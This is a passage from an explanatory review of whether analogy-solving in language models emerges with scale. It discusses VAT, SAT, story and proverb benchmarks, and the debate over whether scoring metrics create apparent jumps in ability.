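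It is also possible that code-davinci-002 could still solve verbal analogies but the test failed to show it. Text-davinci-002, a version of this variant fine-tuned on prompts and responses, did well. Such fine-tuning usually involves far less text than the original training, so it seems more likely to make an existing ability accessible than to create a new one. Webb and colleagues suggest that it made the models' "latent capabilities" easier to test without examples.

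The notation may have contributed to the low score. The double colon is part of the syntax of C++ and some other programming languages, so a model that had just been trained on code might have read an analogy as a line of a program. The growing prompt could have made the problem worse, because if a model answers at random, about half of the analogies in its prompt will soon be wrong. Adding an instruction in plain English or a few correctly answered examples could test both ideas, but Webb and colleagues report neither test for the VAT.

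Someone guessing on all 80 items would usually score between 39% and 61%, while text-davinci-003 scored above 84%. Two models with the same number of parameters therefore differed by at least 23 points, and probably by 30 or more. The small number of items can't explain a gap this wide.

The comparison shows how different kinds of training affected VAT performance, but it does not show the effect of model size. Each variant had more training than the one before, yet performance fell after the training on code and recovered after the fine-tuning on prompts and responses.

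A fair test of the effect of size therefore needs models with the same kind of training. If the smaller model were trained like code-davinci-002 and the larger one like text-davinci-003, the larger model could score 30 points higher for reasons unrelated to its size.

### Which senses of "emergent" the variants support

The original davinci provides the best evidence that GPT-3 could solve analogies without direct training. It did relatively well even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict web text. Text-davinci-003 provides less clear evidence because OpenAI had also fine-tuned it on prompts and responses, and Webb and colleagues do not establish whether these included analogy problems. The growing prompt complicates the result for both models, although it didn't change their parameters.

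The four variants are all the same size, so they can't show that the ability appears with scale, whether gradually or abruptly. They do show that 175 billion parameters are not enough for a good VAT score. The drop in code-davinci-002's score, which may have been unexpected, came from a change in training.

### What Webb and colleagues concluded

Based on all their tests, Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 "appears to display an emergent ability to reason by analogy". They call the results "extremely surprising" because researchers commonly believed that neural networks could do well on narrow tasks but not generalize robustly to new problems.

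They caution that GPT-3 has no long-term memory of particular events, so it can't search past experience for a useful comparison, and it retains nothing from an analogy once the text leaves its prompt. It also reasoned poorly about physical objects. It was worse than college students at recognizing when two stories had the same causal structure, especially when the stories were about different subjects.

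Webb and colleagues leave open how GPT-3 solves analogies. It may have developed mechanisms similar to those that people use, or it may process a whole problem at once where people would break it into parts. But they are certain that it did not learn the way people do, because it was trained on vastly more text than any person encounters. Since that text came from people, Webb and colleagues call GPT-3's analogical ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

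Most of these caveats have little bearing on the VAT, which doesn't require remembering past events, using tools or following a story. Prompt format may matter more. GPT-3 did worse on letter-string problems when Webb and colleagues removed a short introductory phrase or wrote the problem as a sentence, although its scores stayed within the human range. They report VAT results only in colon notation, so it is unclear how much those scores depend on the format.

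In a reply to critics, Webb et al. (2025) defend their broader conclusion, arguing that new results on altered problems further support an emergent capacity for analogy and are evidence against simple imitation of the training data. Those results come from models that could write and run code, and the reply includes no new VAT scores.

### Later models

Webb and colleagues did not run the VAT on GPT-4. They lacked access to its API, so they tested it only on the story analogies, which they entered into the ChatGPT website.

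A brief search found no VAT scores for models released between 2024 and 2026. The replication by De Varda and colleagues, which used the open model Mixtral-8x7B, omits verbal analogies. So does *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tests GPT models on variants of the digit matrices, letter strings and story analogies. Johnson and colleagues tested eight language models on verbal analogies, but used the Dutch items rather than the VAT. In May 2026, Donvito and Lieto knew of no systematic assessment of recent systems such as GPT 5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

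The VAT would be a poor way to compare the strongest current models. Text-davinci-003 answered at least 68 of the 80 items correctly, so a newer model could gain at most 12, and some items have questionable answers.

Asking models to produce the final word themselves is a more demanding test. *Parallelograms Strike Back* (2026) reports that language models generate better analogies than people do. In the parallelogram model it uses, as in the Word2vec procedure, the step from the first word to the second should be parallel to the step from the third to the fourth. The language models' answers fit this pattern better than people's did. The parallelogram pattern also seems to describe which analogies people judge to be good, though it may be a poor account of how people come up with them.

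## How analogy accuracy changes with model size

More than two years before the UCLA study, OpenAI tested eight models on 374 verbal analogies from old SAT exams. The models, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, ranged from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. OpenAI built them as a single series so that it could compare them, which makes these results more informative about size than most later ones.

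### SAT analogies at eight sizes

Each SAT question gives one pair of words and five other pairs, and the student picks the one with the same relation. For example, *audacious : boldness* matches *sanctimonious : hypocrisy*, not *remorseful : misdeed*. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI tested every model with 0, 1, and 20 solved examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 20 examples |
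|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 35.6% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 350 million | 39.0% | 41.2% | 40.4% |
| 760 million | 45.2% | 43.1% | 42.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 44.1% | 46.5% | 40.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 50.0% | 55.1% | 48.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 49.2% | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 13 billion | 52.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 175 billion | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

Accuracy rises fairly steadily with model size. The margin of error on each score is about 5 points, so the small dips are weak evidence of a real decline. The smallest model already has some ability to solve these problems, because its score is above chance and someone guessing on 374 questions would almost never reach 30%.

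With 20 examples, accuracy rose by nearly 12 points between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. This was the largest gain between neighbouring models in the upper half of the range, but these two models were also by far the furthest apart in size, differing by a factor of more than 13. A straight line fitted to the seven smaller models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size rises by about 11 points for each tenfold increase. It predicts 67% for the largest model, which actually scored 65.2%. The same method predicts 71% with one example and 63% with none, both well above GPT-3's actual scores. None of the three curves has the unexpected upward jump that the strict definition of emergence requires.

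The benefit of examples is a better candidate for a sudden jump with model size. In the seven smaller models, 20 examples changed accuracy by between −5 and +3 points, which could all be chance. In the largest model, they added 11.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance alone. As with three-digit addition, we can't tell whether the change was sudden, because the series has no models between 13 billion parameters and the largest. The effect of examples also matters for the UCLA study, where the prompt accumulated completed analogies. If only large models gain much from such a prompt, testing smaller models the same way would exaggerate how much size matters for solving a single analogy.

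OpenAI compares these scores with an average of 57% among college applicants. Peter Turney and Michael Littman, who had helped to collect the questions, published that estimate in 2005, based on applicants' scores on the whole verbal SAT, which also included sentence completion and reading passages. If applicants found analogies easier or harder than the other questions, the estimate is off by an unknown amount. GPT-3's score of 53.7% without examples is too close to 57% to establish a difference, but its 65.2% with 20 examples is probably above the applicants' average.

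Some of the improvement with size may come from knowing more words. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, found that BERT's vocabulary lacked about 29% of the terms in the SAT set, compared with 9% in a set of scientific and metaphorical analogies. BERT splits such terms into pieces, and they are usually rare in its training text. A larger model that knows what *sanctimonious* means will score higher on the SAT set even if it is no better at mapping relations. Most VAT words are common, so accuracy on the VAT could rise less steeply with size.

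### Gentner's stories at two sizes

The comparisons on story analogies, where GPT-3 did worse than people, cover fewer model sizes. Webb and colleagues used 18 problems that Gentner and two colleagues had published in 1993. Each problem has a source story and two possible matches with similar events, but only one match has the same causal structure as the source. In one source story, a principal refuses to raise teachers' pay, and a teacher sets fire to the principal's office in revenge. In the correct match, a captain refuses a sailor time off, and the sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the incorrect match, the sailor attacks the cabin out of impatience, before the captain has refused anything.

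*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two OpenAI models on these problems. The study ran each problem 100 times, with the correct story first in half of the runs.

| Solver | Plain prompt | With hints the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 85% | 92% |
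| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 89% |
| People | 85% | not tested |

Unlike GPT-3, the larger Llama did as well as people on the plain prompt. Inani and colleagues give GPT-3's accuracy as 67% in one place and 75% in another, both below the human average. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, so only the Llama comparison has a known size difference.

Results from only two model sizes can't show whether the increase from 65% to 85% was part of a steady climb or happened almost entirely just below 70 billion parameters. The increase also amounts to fewer than four of the 18 problems. Repeating each problem 100 times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in generalizing from only 18 problems. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error from that uncertainty is about 16 percentage points.

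Inani and colleagues used a 110-million-parameter version of BERT to turn each story into a vector, and chose the match whose vector was closer to the source story's. This method got 78% right, more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama did when it answered in words. The differences in similarity were small, and the problems that were easy for BERT were not the ones that were easy for people. Still, a small model's low score on this test doesn't show that it lacks the information needed to answer.

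Larger models were also no more like people in which problems they got wrong. Only GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt had accuracy that clearly correlated with people's across the 18 problems (r = 0.53), and the most accurate model, the larger Llama, had the weakest correlations. Inani and colleagues ran eight such comparisons, so one positive result could easily be luck. They also note that a model with nearly perfect scores leaves little variation to correlate.

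### Short and long stories at three sizes

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case against the idea that larger models are always better at analogies in *AnaloBench*. They wrote 340 one-sentence stories in groups that share an abstract meaning. For instance, "You can't pour from an empty cup" belongs with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". They then used GPT-4 to expand each story into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences. Models had to choose a story's best match from four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

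Ye and colleagues conclude that size helps with one-sentence stories but offers minimal gains on longer ones. The scores of two families that they tested at three sizes are less uniform than that:

| Model | Parameters | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | 7 billion | 35.6% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| LLaMA2-chat | 13 billion | 40.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA2-chat | 70 billion | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.5% |
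| Tulu2 | 7 billion | 50.0% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Tulu2 | 13 billion | 55.3% | 25.6% | 23.8% |
| Tulu2 | 70 billion | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |

On one-sentence stories, both families improve steadily with size. A line through the scores of the two smaller LLaMA2-chat models predicts 55% for the largest, almost exactly its actual score. For Tulu2, the line predicts 70%, and the largest model scored 72%. On 10-sentence stories, both families stay near chance at 7 and 13 billion parameters and are well above it at 70 billion. For Tulu2, the line predicts 27%, but the largest model scored 51%. Wei and colleagues call this pattern emergent, and the 10-sentence results are the clearest example of it among these studies.

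The results are still weak evidence of a sudden change. The two smaller models are close in size, so a small error in either score could change the prediction for Tulu2 a lot. If each of the 340 stories supplied one question, that prediction could be off by about 20 points. The results also include no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model might have scored 38%, which would make the increase look gradual.

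The longer stories contain the same analogies as the short ones, surrounded by extra detail. Tulu2 with 13 billion parameters found the right match for more than half of the one-sentence stories, so it could recognize many of these analogies, but it couldn't find them in 10-sentence stories. The jump in accuracy at 70 billion parameters therefore seems to reflect the ability to pick out the main point of a longer story at least as much as the ability to match relations.

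At 30 sentences, even the 70-billion-parameter models did little better than chance. GPT-4 scored 61%, though, so the task was not beyond language models. GPT-4 had written the stories, which might have given it an advantage, so Ye and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write a second set. GPT-4 scored 58% on that set. Because GPT-4's size is unknown, its scores can't show how accuracy changes with size, but they undermine the broader claim that performance on long stories doesn't improve as models get better.

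Three human annotators scored 96%, 73% and 73% at the three lengths. They discussed their disagreements and gave joint answers, so these scores probably overstate what one person would score. At the longest length, they answered only 30 questions, which gives a margin of error of 16 points, and GPT-4's 61% falls within it.

### Proverbs at five sizes

Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, tested how well 14 recent open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, could pick the proverb that fits a short scenario. In a Japanese item, a teacher checks an exam paper twice for errors before handing it out, and the right answer is a proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Like a four-term analogy, the task requires recognizing a relation that holds across different subjects.

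For English, they used ePiC, an existing set of proverb problems from BIG-Bench with five options each. They built new sets with four options in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. Google's Gemma 3 family covers the widest range of sizes:

| Gemma 3 | English (chance 20%) | Arabic (chance 25%) | Amharic (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 18.4% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion | 32.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% |
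| 4 billion | 62.4% | 50.6% | 30.3% |
| 12 billion | 81.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% |
| 27 billion | 83.0% | 70.1% | 41.3% |

In English, accuracy is at chance for the smallest model, rises by 30 points between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and levels off after 12 billion. Extrapolating from the two smallest models would have underestimated the third model's accuracy. The rise is steep but spread over several sizes, since the 1-billion-parameter model was already above chance. Haj Ahmed and Grissom describe the Arabic curve as roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

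The smallest model's chance score is weak evidence about its analogical reasoning, because it chose option D almost 90% of the time. Haj Ahmed and Grissom take this as a sign that it had not learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's even smaller 125-million-parameter model beat chance on the SAT, but OpenAI compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of asking it to name an option. The smallest Gemma model might have scored higher if Haj Ahmed and Grissom had done the same.

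The Amharic results show how much the effect of model size can depend on skills other than analogy. Most of the 14 models stayed near chance in Amharic at every size, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, which scored 31% in Amharic and 82% in English. Haj Ahmed and Grissom attribute this to poor knowledge of the language, since the models could solve the same kind of problem in other languages. The quality of the Amharic questions is more doubtful, because automated checks flagged over a third of them, but removing those questions changed the scores of the five best models by no more than 1.3 points.

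Improvement also leveled off at different sizes in different families. Qwen 3 gained 21 points in Arabic between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but only two between 8 and 32 billion. On the English set, Qwen 3 exceeded the Mechanical Turk workers' average of 70% at 4 billion parameters.

### The BIG-Bench task on the list of emergent abilities

BIG-Bench also includes an analogical similarity task. A model reads two short episodes and chooses one of seven labels for how they are alike, such as "literal similarity", "surface similarity" or "false analogy". Wei and colleagues list this task among those that emerged only with PaLM.

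This is the most direct support for calling an analogy task emergent in the strict sense, but PaLM came in just three sizes, of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Each is about eight times as large as the one before, so accuracy could have risen gradually between them. The labels also complicate the result, because a model could detect that two episodes share a causal structure and still not choose the one of the seven terms that a psychologist would use. The VAT needs no such terminology, so a late rise on this task doesn't imply a late rise on the VAT.

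### When the larger model learned less

Petersen and van der Plas fine-tuned BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (340 million) on analogies. Their data contained 4,930 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", half of them false. Training adjusted each model so that the difference between its vectors for A and B pointed in the same direction as the difference between those for C and D in true analogies, but not in false ones.

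| Test | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an analogy true or false | 52% | 72% | 54% | 59% |
| Choosing the true one of two | 69% | 84% | 66% | 68% |
| Jones's near and distant analogies | 53% | 69% | 58% | 57% |

Chance is 50% on all three tests. Before fine-tuning, BERT-large and the smaller model were about equally accurate, so tripling the number of parameters had made little difference. After fine-tuning, the smaller model was ahead by 12 to 16 points. In their later survey, Petersen and colleagues describe BERT-large as "unable to learn", although it improved slightly on two of the tests.

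Petersen and van der Plas suggest that BERT-large was too big to learn from so few examples. Their training settings may also have been a poor fit for the model, because they used the same settings throughout without tuning them. In a variant of the experiment that trained an ordinary classifier, BERT-large labeled every analogy as true, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit on what the model could represent.

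The result concerns how well a model learns from a small amount of special training. GPT-3 had no such training on the SAT analogies, so the two findings don't conflict. But they show that the claim that larger models are better at analogies needs to specify how the models learned the task.

### Models of the same size can differ by 20 points or more

If size largely determined accuracy, models of the same size would score about the same. They often don't:

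| Test | Size | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence stories | 13 billion | XwinLM, 28% | Tulu2, 55% |
| One-sentence stories | 70 billion | LLaMA2-chat, 56% | Tulu2, 72% |
| English proverbs | 8 billion | Aya 23, 59% | Aya Expanse, 69% |
| English proverbs | 8 billion | Aya 23, 59% | Qwen 3, 80% |

The story models XwinLM, LLaMA2-chat and Tulu2 are all fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2. At a given size they share the same original training, so comparing them isolates the effect of fine-tuning. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning alone accounts for a gap of 27 points. The four variants of GPT-3 showed a similar effect on the VAT.

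Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to emerge with scale. On matching short stories, XwinLM scored 28% at 13 billion parameters, barely above chance, and 66% at 70 billion. Tulu2 scored 55% with the same 13-billion-parameter base model, so that base could already support the ability and XwinLM's fine-tuning failed to bring it out. A study that had used only XwinLM might have reported that the ability appears somewhere between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

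Both Aya models come from Cohere, but Aya Expanse is newer and had more targeted multilingual training. Qwen 3 differs from both in almost everything except size, and it generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives it extra computation on each question. Such differences can outweigh a large difference in parameter count. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters beat Aya 23 with 35 billion on English proverbs, 78% to 75%. On one-sentence stories, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr matched the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat. Petersen and colleagues mention an older case, in which RoBERTa, with well under a billion parameters, and GPT-3 both solved analogies at about the level of 11-year-old children.

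Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but not always all of them. Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter model, so part of the Gemma curve may be due to data. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 on Gentner's stories is even harder to attribute to size, because OpenAI has published so little about how the two models differ.

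### A size sweep for the VAT

A search found no study that tested several sizes of one model family on the VAT. Such a study would now be cheap to run with open models and could avoid most of the problems described above.

The best starting point is Pythia, a family of eight models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *ExpertLens* (2025), all of them learned from the same data in the same order. Each model is at most about 2.6 times as large as the next smallest, so a sudden jump in accuracy would be hard to miss. EleutherAI also released copies of each model saved during training, which help separate the effect of parameter count from that of computation. The 12-billion-parameter model had used about as much computation one-twelfth of the way through its training as the 1-billion-parameter model had by the end. If the two score the same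 at those points, computation matters more than the number of parameters.

Even the largest Pythia model is poor by current standards. *ExpertLens* reports that average accuracy on eight general benchmarks rises only from 27% to 32% between the smallest and largest models. Qwen 3 would extend this range. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists base versions from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. Comparing Pythia at 12 billion parameters with Qwen 3 at 14 billion would give a rough estimate of the benefit of better training at nearly the same size.

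The testing procedure would need some changes from the UCLA study:

1. Give each item in a fresh prompt, so that larger models don't gain more from earlier items. Then repeat the test with a fixed set of correctly solved examples, to measure that benefit separately.
2. Add the 200 analogies from Sternberg and Nigro and the 120 from Jones and colleagues. With the VAT's 80 items alone, the margin of error at 70% correct is 10 points. With all 400 items, it is about 4.5.
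3. Fit a curve to the smaller models and write down its prediction before testing the largest. This makes "not predicted by extrapolation" something that the study can check.
4. Record the probability of each answer as well as whether the model chose correctly, because the choice of score can change the shape of a curve.

A sudden rise from chance on the VAT would be surprising, since Word2vec and the early language models that Snefjella and colleagues tested already scored well above chance. Even a small Pythia model probably has enough information about words to beat 50%. It could still score at chance if it couldn't process the colon notation, as may have happened with the GPT-3 variant trained on code.

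Qwen 3 would help tell these possibilities apart, because Alibaba released both a base and a fine-tuned version at each size up to 14 billion parameters. If the smallest base model scored 50% and its fine-tuned counterpart scored 70%, the obstacle would probably be the format rather than the number of parameters.

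## Whether the scoring method creates the sudden jump

A model's score can jump even though its answers improve gradually. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this explains many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. It claimed that the models' probabilities changed smoothly with size, and that the jumps came from how researchers scored the output. The argument is strong for long answers that must be exactly right, but much weaker for two-choice items like those in the VAT.

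### How exact match turns a gradual gain into a jump

Exact match gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. Suppose an answer has r tokens and a model gets each one right with probability q. The chance of getting them all right is q multiplied by itself r times:

exact-match accuracy = q^r

For a five-token answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (q) | All five right | Wrong tokens, on average |
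|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

For a five-token answer, exact-match accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as q goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 42 points as q goes from 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of wrong tokens falls by one in both cases, so a researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress. In general, a small gain in q raises accuracy by r × q^(r−1) times that gain. For five tokens, this factor is about 0.3 when q is 0.5 and 3.3 when q is 0.9.

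Schaeffer and colleagues multiply the probabilities as if the tokens were independent, which they acknowledge is not true. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) avoids this assumption by defining q as the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right. The formula is then exact, as long as q is the same at every step.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume, in line with scaling laws, that the average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. Since q equals e^(−loss), q rises smoothly too.

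A small test can make the rise look more sudden. If q is 0.3, a model gets about one five-token answer in 400 exactly right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test nearly four times out of five. Wide gaps between the largest model sizes have a similar effect.

Multiple-choice grading also gives a model full credit for a question if the right option has the highest probability, however narrow its lead, and no credit otherwise.

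### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy jumped with size for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to reach the right answer. The models improved smoothly with size on this score. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as q^r predicts.

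Berti and colleagues dispute this reading in their survey. They point out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but off by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but that doesn't rule it out for checking whether the output changes gradually, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues used it. Berti and colleagues also object that one of the graphs has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The rise is real, but accuracy that follows q^r can rise that much when q improves steadily.

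A more serious problem is that the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the second-largest, which has 6.7 billion. This gap makes it hard to show whether a change was sudden or smooth.

The second test used published BIG-Bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence on at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is weak evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most tasks use those two metrics, because most emergent abilities would then appear under them anyway.

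The 5-of-39 figure also depends on a cutoff. The emergence score divides a model family's total change in performance by its typical change between neighbouring sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, this score had to exceed 100 for a result to count as emergent. Accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four sizes would give an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues suggest that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as well. However, Schaeffer and colleagues note that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give researchers nearly 90,000 combinations to search, and that some would look emergent by chance.

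Schaeffer and colleagues could change the scoring method directly for Google's LaMDA models. They took tasks that seemed emergent under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reply that a Brier score can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions with the right answers evenly spread, a model that guesses by always giving option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that guesses by giving every option 25% scores 0.75.

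Du and colleagues calculated the score expected from guessing on the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that the published figures are averages over the options. Only the largest model beat that score. If the assumption is right, the smooth curves show smaller models becoming less overconfident, and the ability to pick the right answer still appears only at the largest size.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in small vision networks. A family of networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly when judged by average error. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They did the same with image classifiers by giving credit only when a network got every image in a group right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how often this has happened with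 language models.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper states more cautiously that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### What the argument predicts for the VAT

The VAT uses two-choice grading, and most answers are a single short word, so r is usually small and q^r is close to q. A different calculation shows how the scoring rule affects the curve.

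For each item, let the margin be the log probability of the right answer minus that of the foil. The model is marked correct if the margin is above zero. If the right answer, *poor*, has a probability of 0.20 and the foil, *wealthy*, has a probability of 0.05, the margin is about 1.4.

Margins differ from item to item. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of items with a margin above zero is then

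accuracy = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| μ/σ | Accuracy | Items right out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 55 |
| 1 | 84% | 67 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 75 |

The second and third rows match the scores of Word2vec and the average person, though neither of them chose answers by log probability.

This curve is steepest at chance and flattens as accuracy rises. The first half-unit of μ/σ adds 19 points, the next adds 15 and the third adds 9. Exact-match accuracy has the opposite shape, barely rising at first and then climbing quickly. So if larger models prefer the right answers by a steadily growing margin, VAT accuracy should start to rise immediately. If a family of models stayed at 50% over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply, it would be hard to attribute the jump to two-choice grading. Only a small early gain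 could easily be missed, because on 80 items a model with a true accuracy of 60% could be indistinguishable from one that guesses.

The curve can still be steep if most items have similar margins, because those margins then cross zero together. If μ rises from −0.5 to 0.5, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% when σ is 2, but from 2% to 98% when σ is 0.25. The VAT covers four relations and many different words, so a very small σ across the whole test is unlikely.

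A sudden jump caused by the scoring method is more plausible within one relation. In most antonym items, the foil means nearly the same as C. A small model that always chose the near-synonym would get most of the synonym items right and most of the antonym items wrong. If a slightly larger model began to use the first pair of words, it might get many more antonym items right at once, which could raise total accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a related problem: combining easy and hard groups of items hides smoother progress within each group. The average margin for each relation would show such a change more reliably than accuracy on 20 items.

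### How a bias towards one option can delay the rise

Multiple-choice tests can also produce a late jump when a model has to name an option, such as "A" or "B". Suppose the right answer is A half the time, and the model has the same preference for A on every question. This bias raises the margin on items where A is right and lowers it on the others. The table compares an unbiased model with one whose bias is three times σ.

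| Preference for the right answer, divided by σ | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 51% |
| 2 | 98% | 58% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

The biased model's accuracy stays close to chance until its signal for the correct answer is strong enough to outweigh its bias toward A. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the ability appeared late. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which chose option D on almost 90% of the English proverb questions, may have had this problem. The same problem could affect the BIG-Bench task on analogical similarity if small models are biased toward one of its seven labels.

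Webb and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words themselves rather than those of option letters. A general preference for common words could still affect their results, but it helps on some items and hurts on others by varying amounts, so it mainly increases σ, which flattens the curve.

### Why generated letter strings are more exposed

In a letter-string problem, a model might be shown *a b c d* changing to *a b c e* and have to change *i j k l* in the same way, to *i j k m*. If the model must write out the answer and gets credit only when every letter is right, q^r applies. Scores also have no 50% floor, because a random string is almost always wrong. Small models can therefore score near zero while the probability of getting each letter right rises.

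The size of the effect depends on how many letters are uncertain. In this example, the model can copy the first three letters, and only the last requires the rule. If it copies each letter with probability 0.99 and gets the last one right with probability q, accuracy is about 0.97q, so it rises almost linearly with q. A problem that reverses or regroups the letters leaves more of them uncertain. Even then, a model that has found the rule may get all the letters right together, so treating the letters as independent overstates the distortion.

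A gradual rise on the VAT and a sudden one on letter strings could therefore come from the same underlying progress. Researchers could check this by recording the probability the model assigns to each letter, or by offering two complete strings and comparing their probabilities, as on the VAT. If the jump disappeared in the two-choice version, exact-match scoring would be the likely cause.

### A smooth score can also mislead

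Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric doesn't settle the matter, because a smooth score may measure the wrong thing. Suppose three models of increasing size give these invented probabilities after *love : hate :: rich :*

| Model | *poor* | *wealthy* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.7 |
| Medium | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.7 |
| Large | 0.100 | 0.050 | +0.7 |

The probability of the right answer rises tenfold with each step up in model size, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. This appearance of steady progress is misleading, because the medium model is no better than the small one at telling the right answer from the foil. Perhaps the small and medium models have learned only that a word related to *rich* is likely to come next, and only the large model uses the relation between *love* and *hate*.

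Du and colleagues make this objection to a study of BIG-Bench by Xia and colleagues, which tracked how well models predicted the correct options and found smooth improvement on almost every task. Xia and colleagues also found that the models got better at predicting the incorrect options, and that how well they predicted the two kinds of option diverged only towards the end of training. A fair continuous score for the VAT therefore has to compare the answer with the foil, as the margin does.

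In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of margin for grammar during training. They trained small models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them every 100 steps on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For most of the five kinds of grammar they analysed, the margin generally rose during the same period as accuracy. The loss on the training text fell smoothly and did not indicate when each skill would improve.

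That is evidence against the idea that two-choice accuracy jumps while the margin rises gradually. However, Muckatira and colleagues had chosen kinds of grammar on which accuracy started low and reached 80% within 2,000 training steps. Of the 67 sets of sentence pairs, they dropped 19 because the models learned them too early and 27 because the models never reached 80%. The results therefore can't show how common such transitions are.

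### Thresholds in pre-training loss

In the best-known reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss rather than size. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and used 12 sets of problems to test copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

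On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, they stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Two of those four, MMLU and C-Eval, contain four-option exam questions, and the other two contain school maths problems in English and Chinese. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The threshold still appeared with both measures, once they treated any Brier score worse than that from giving all four options equal probability as no real progress.

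The answer format alone is unlikely to explain the sudden jump, because RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, was among the eight tasks that improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks that improved late are simply harder.

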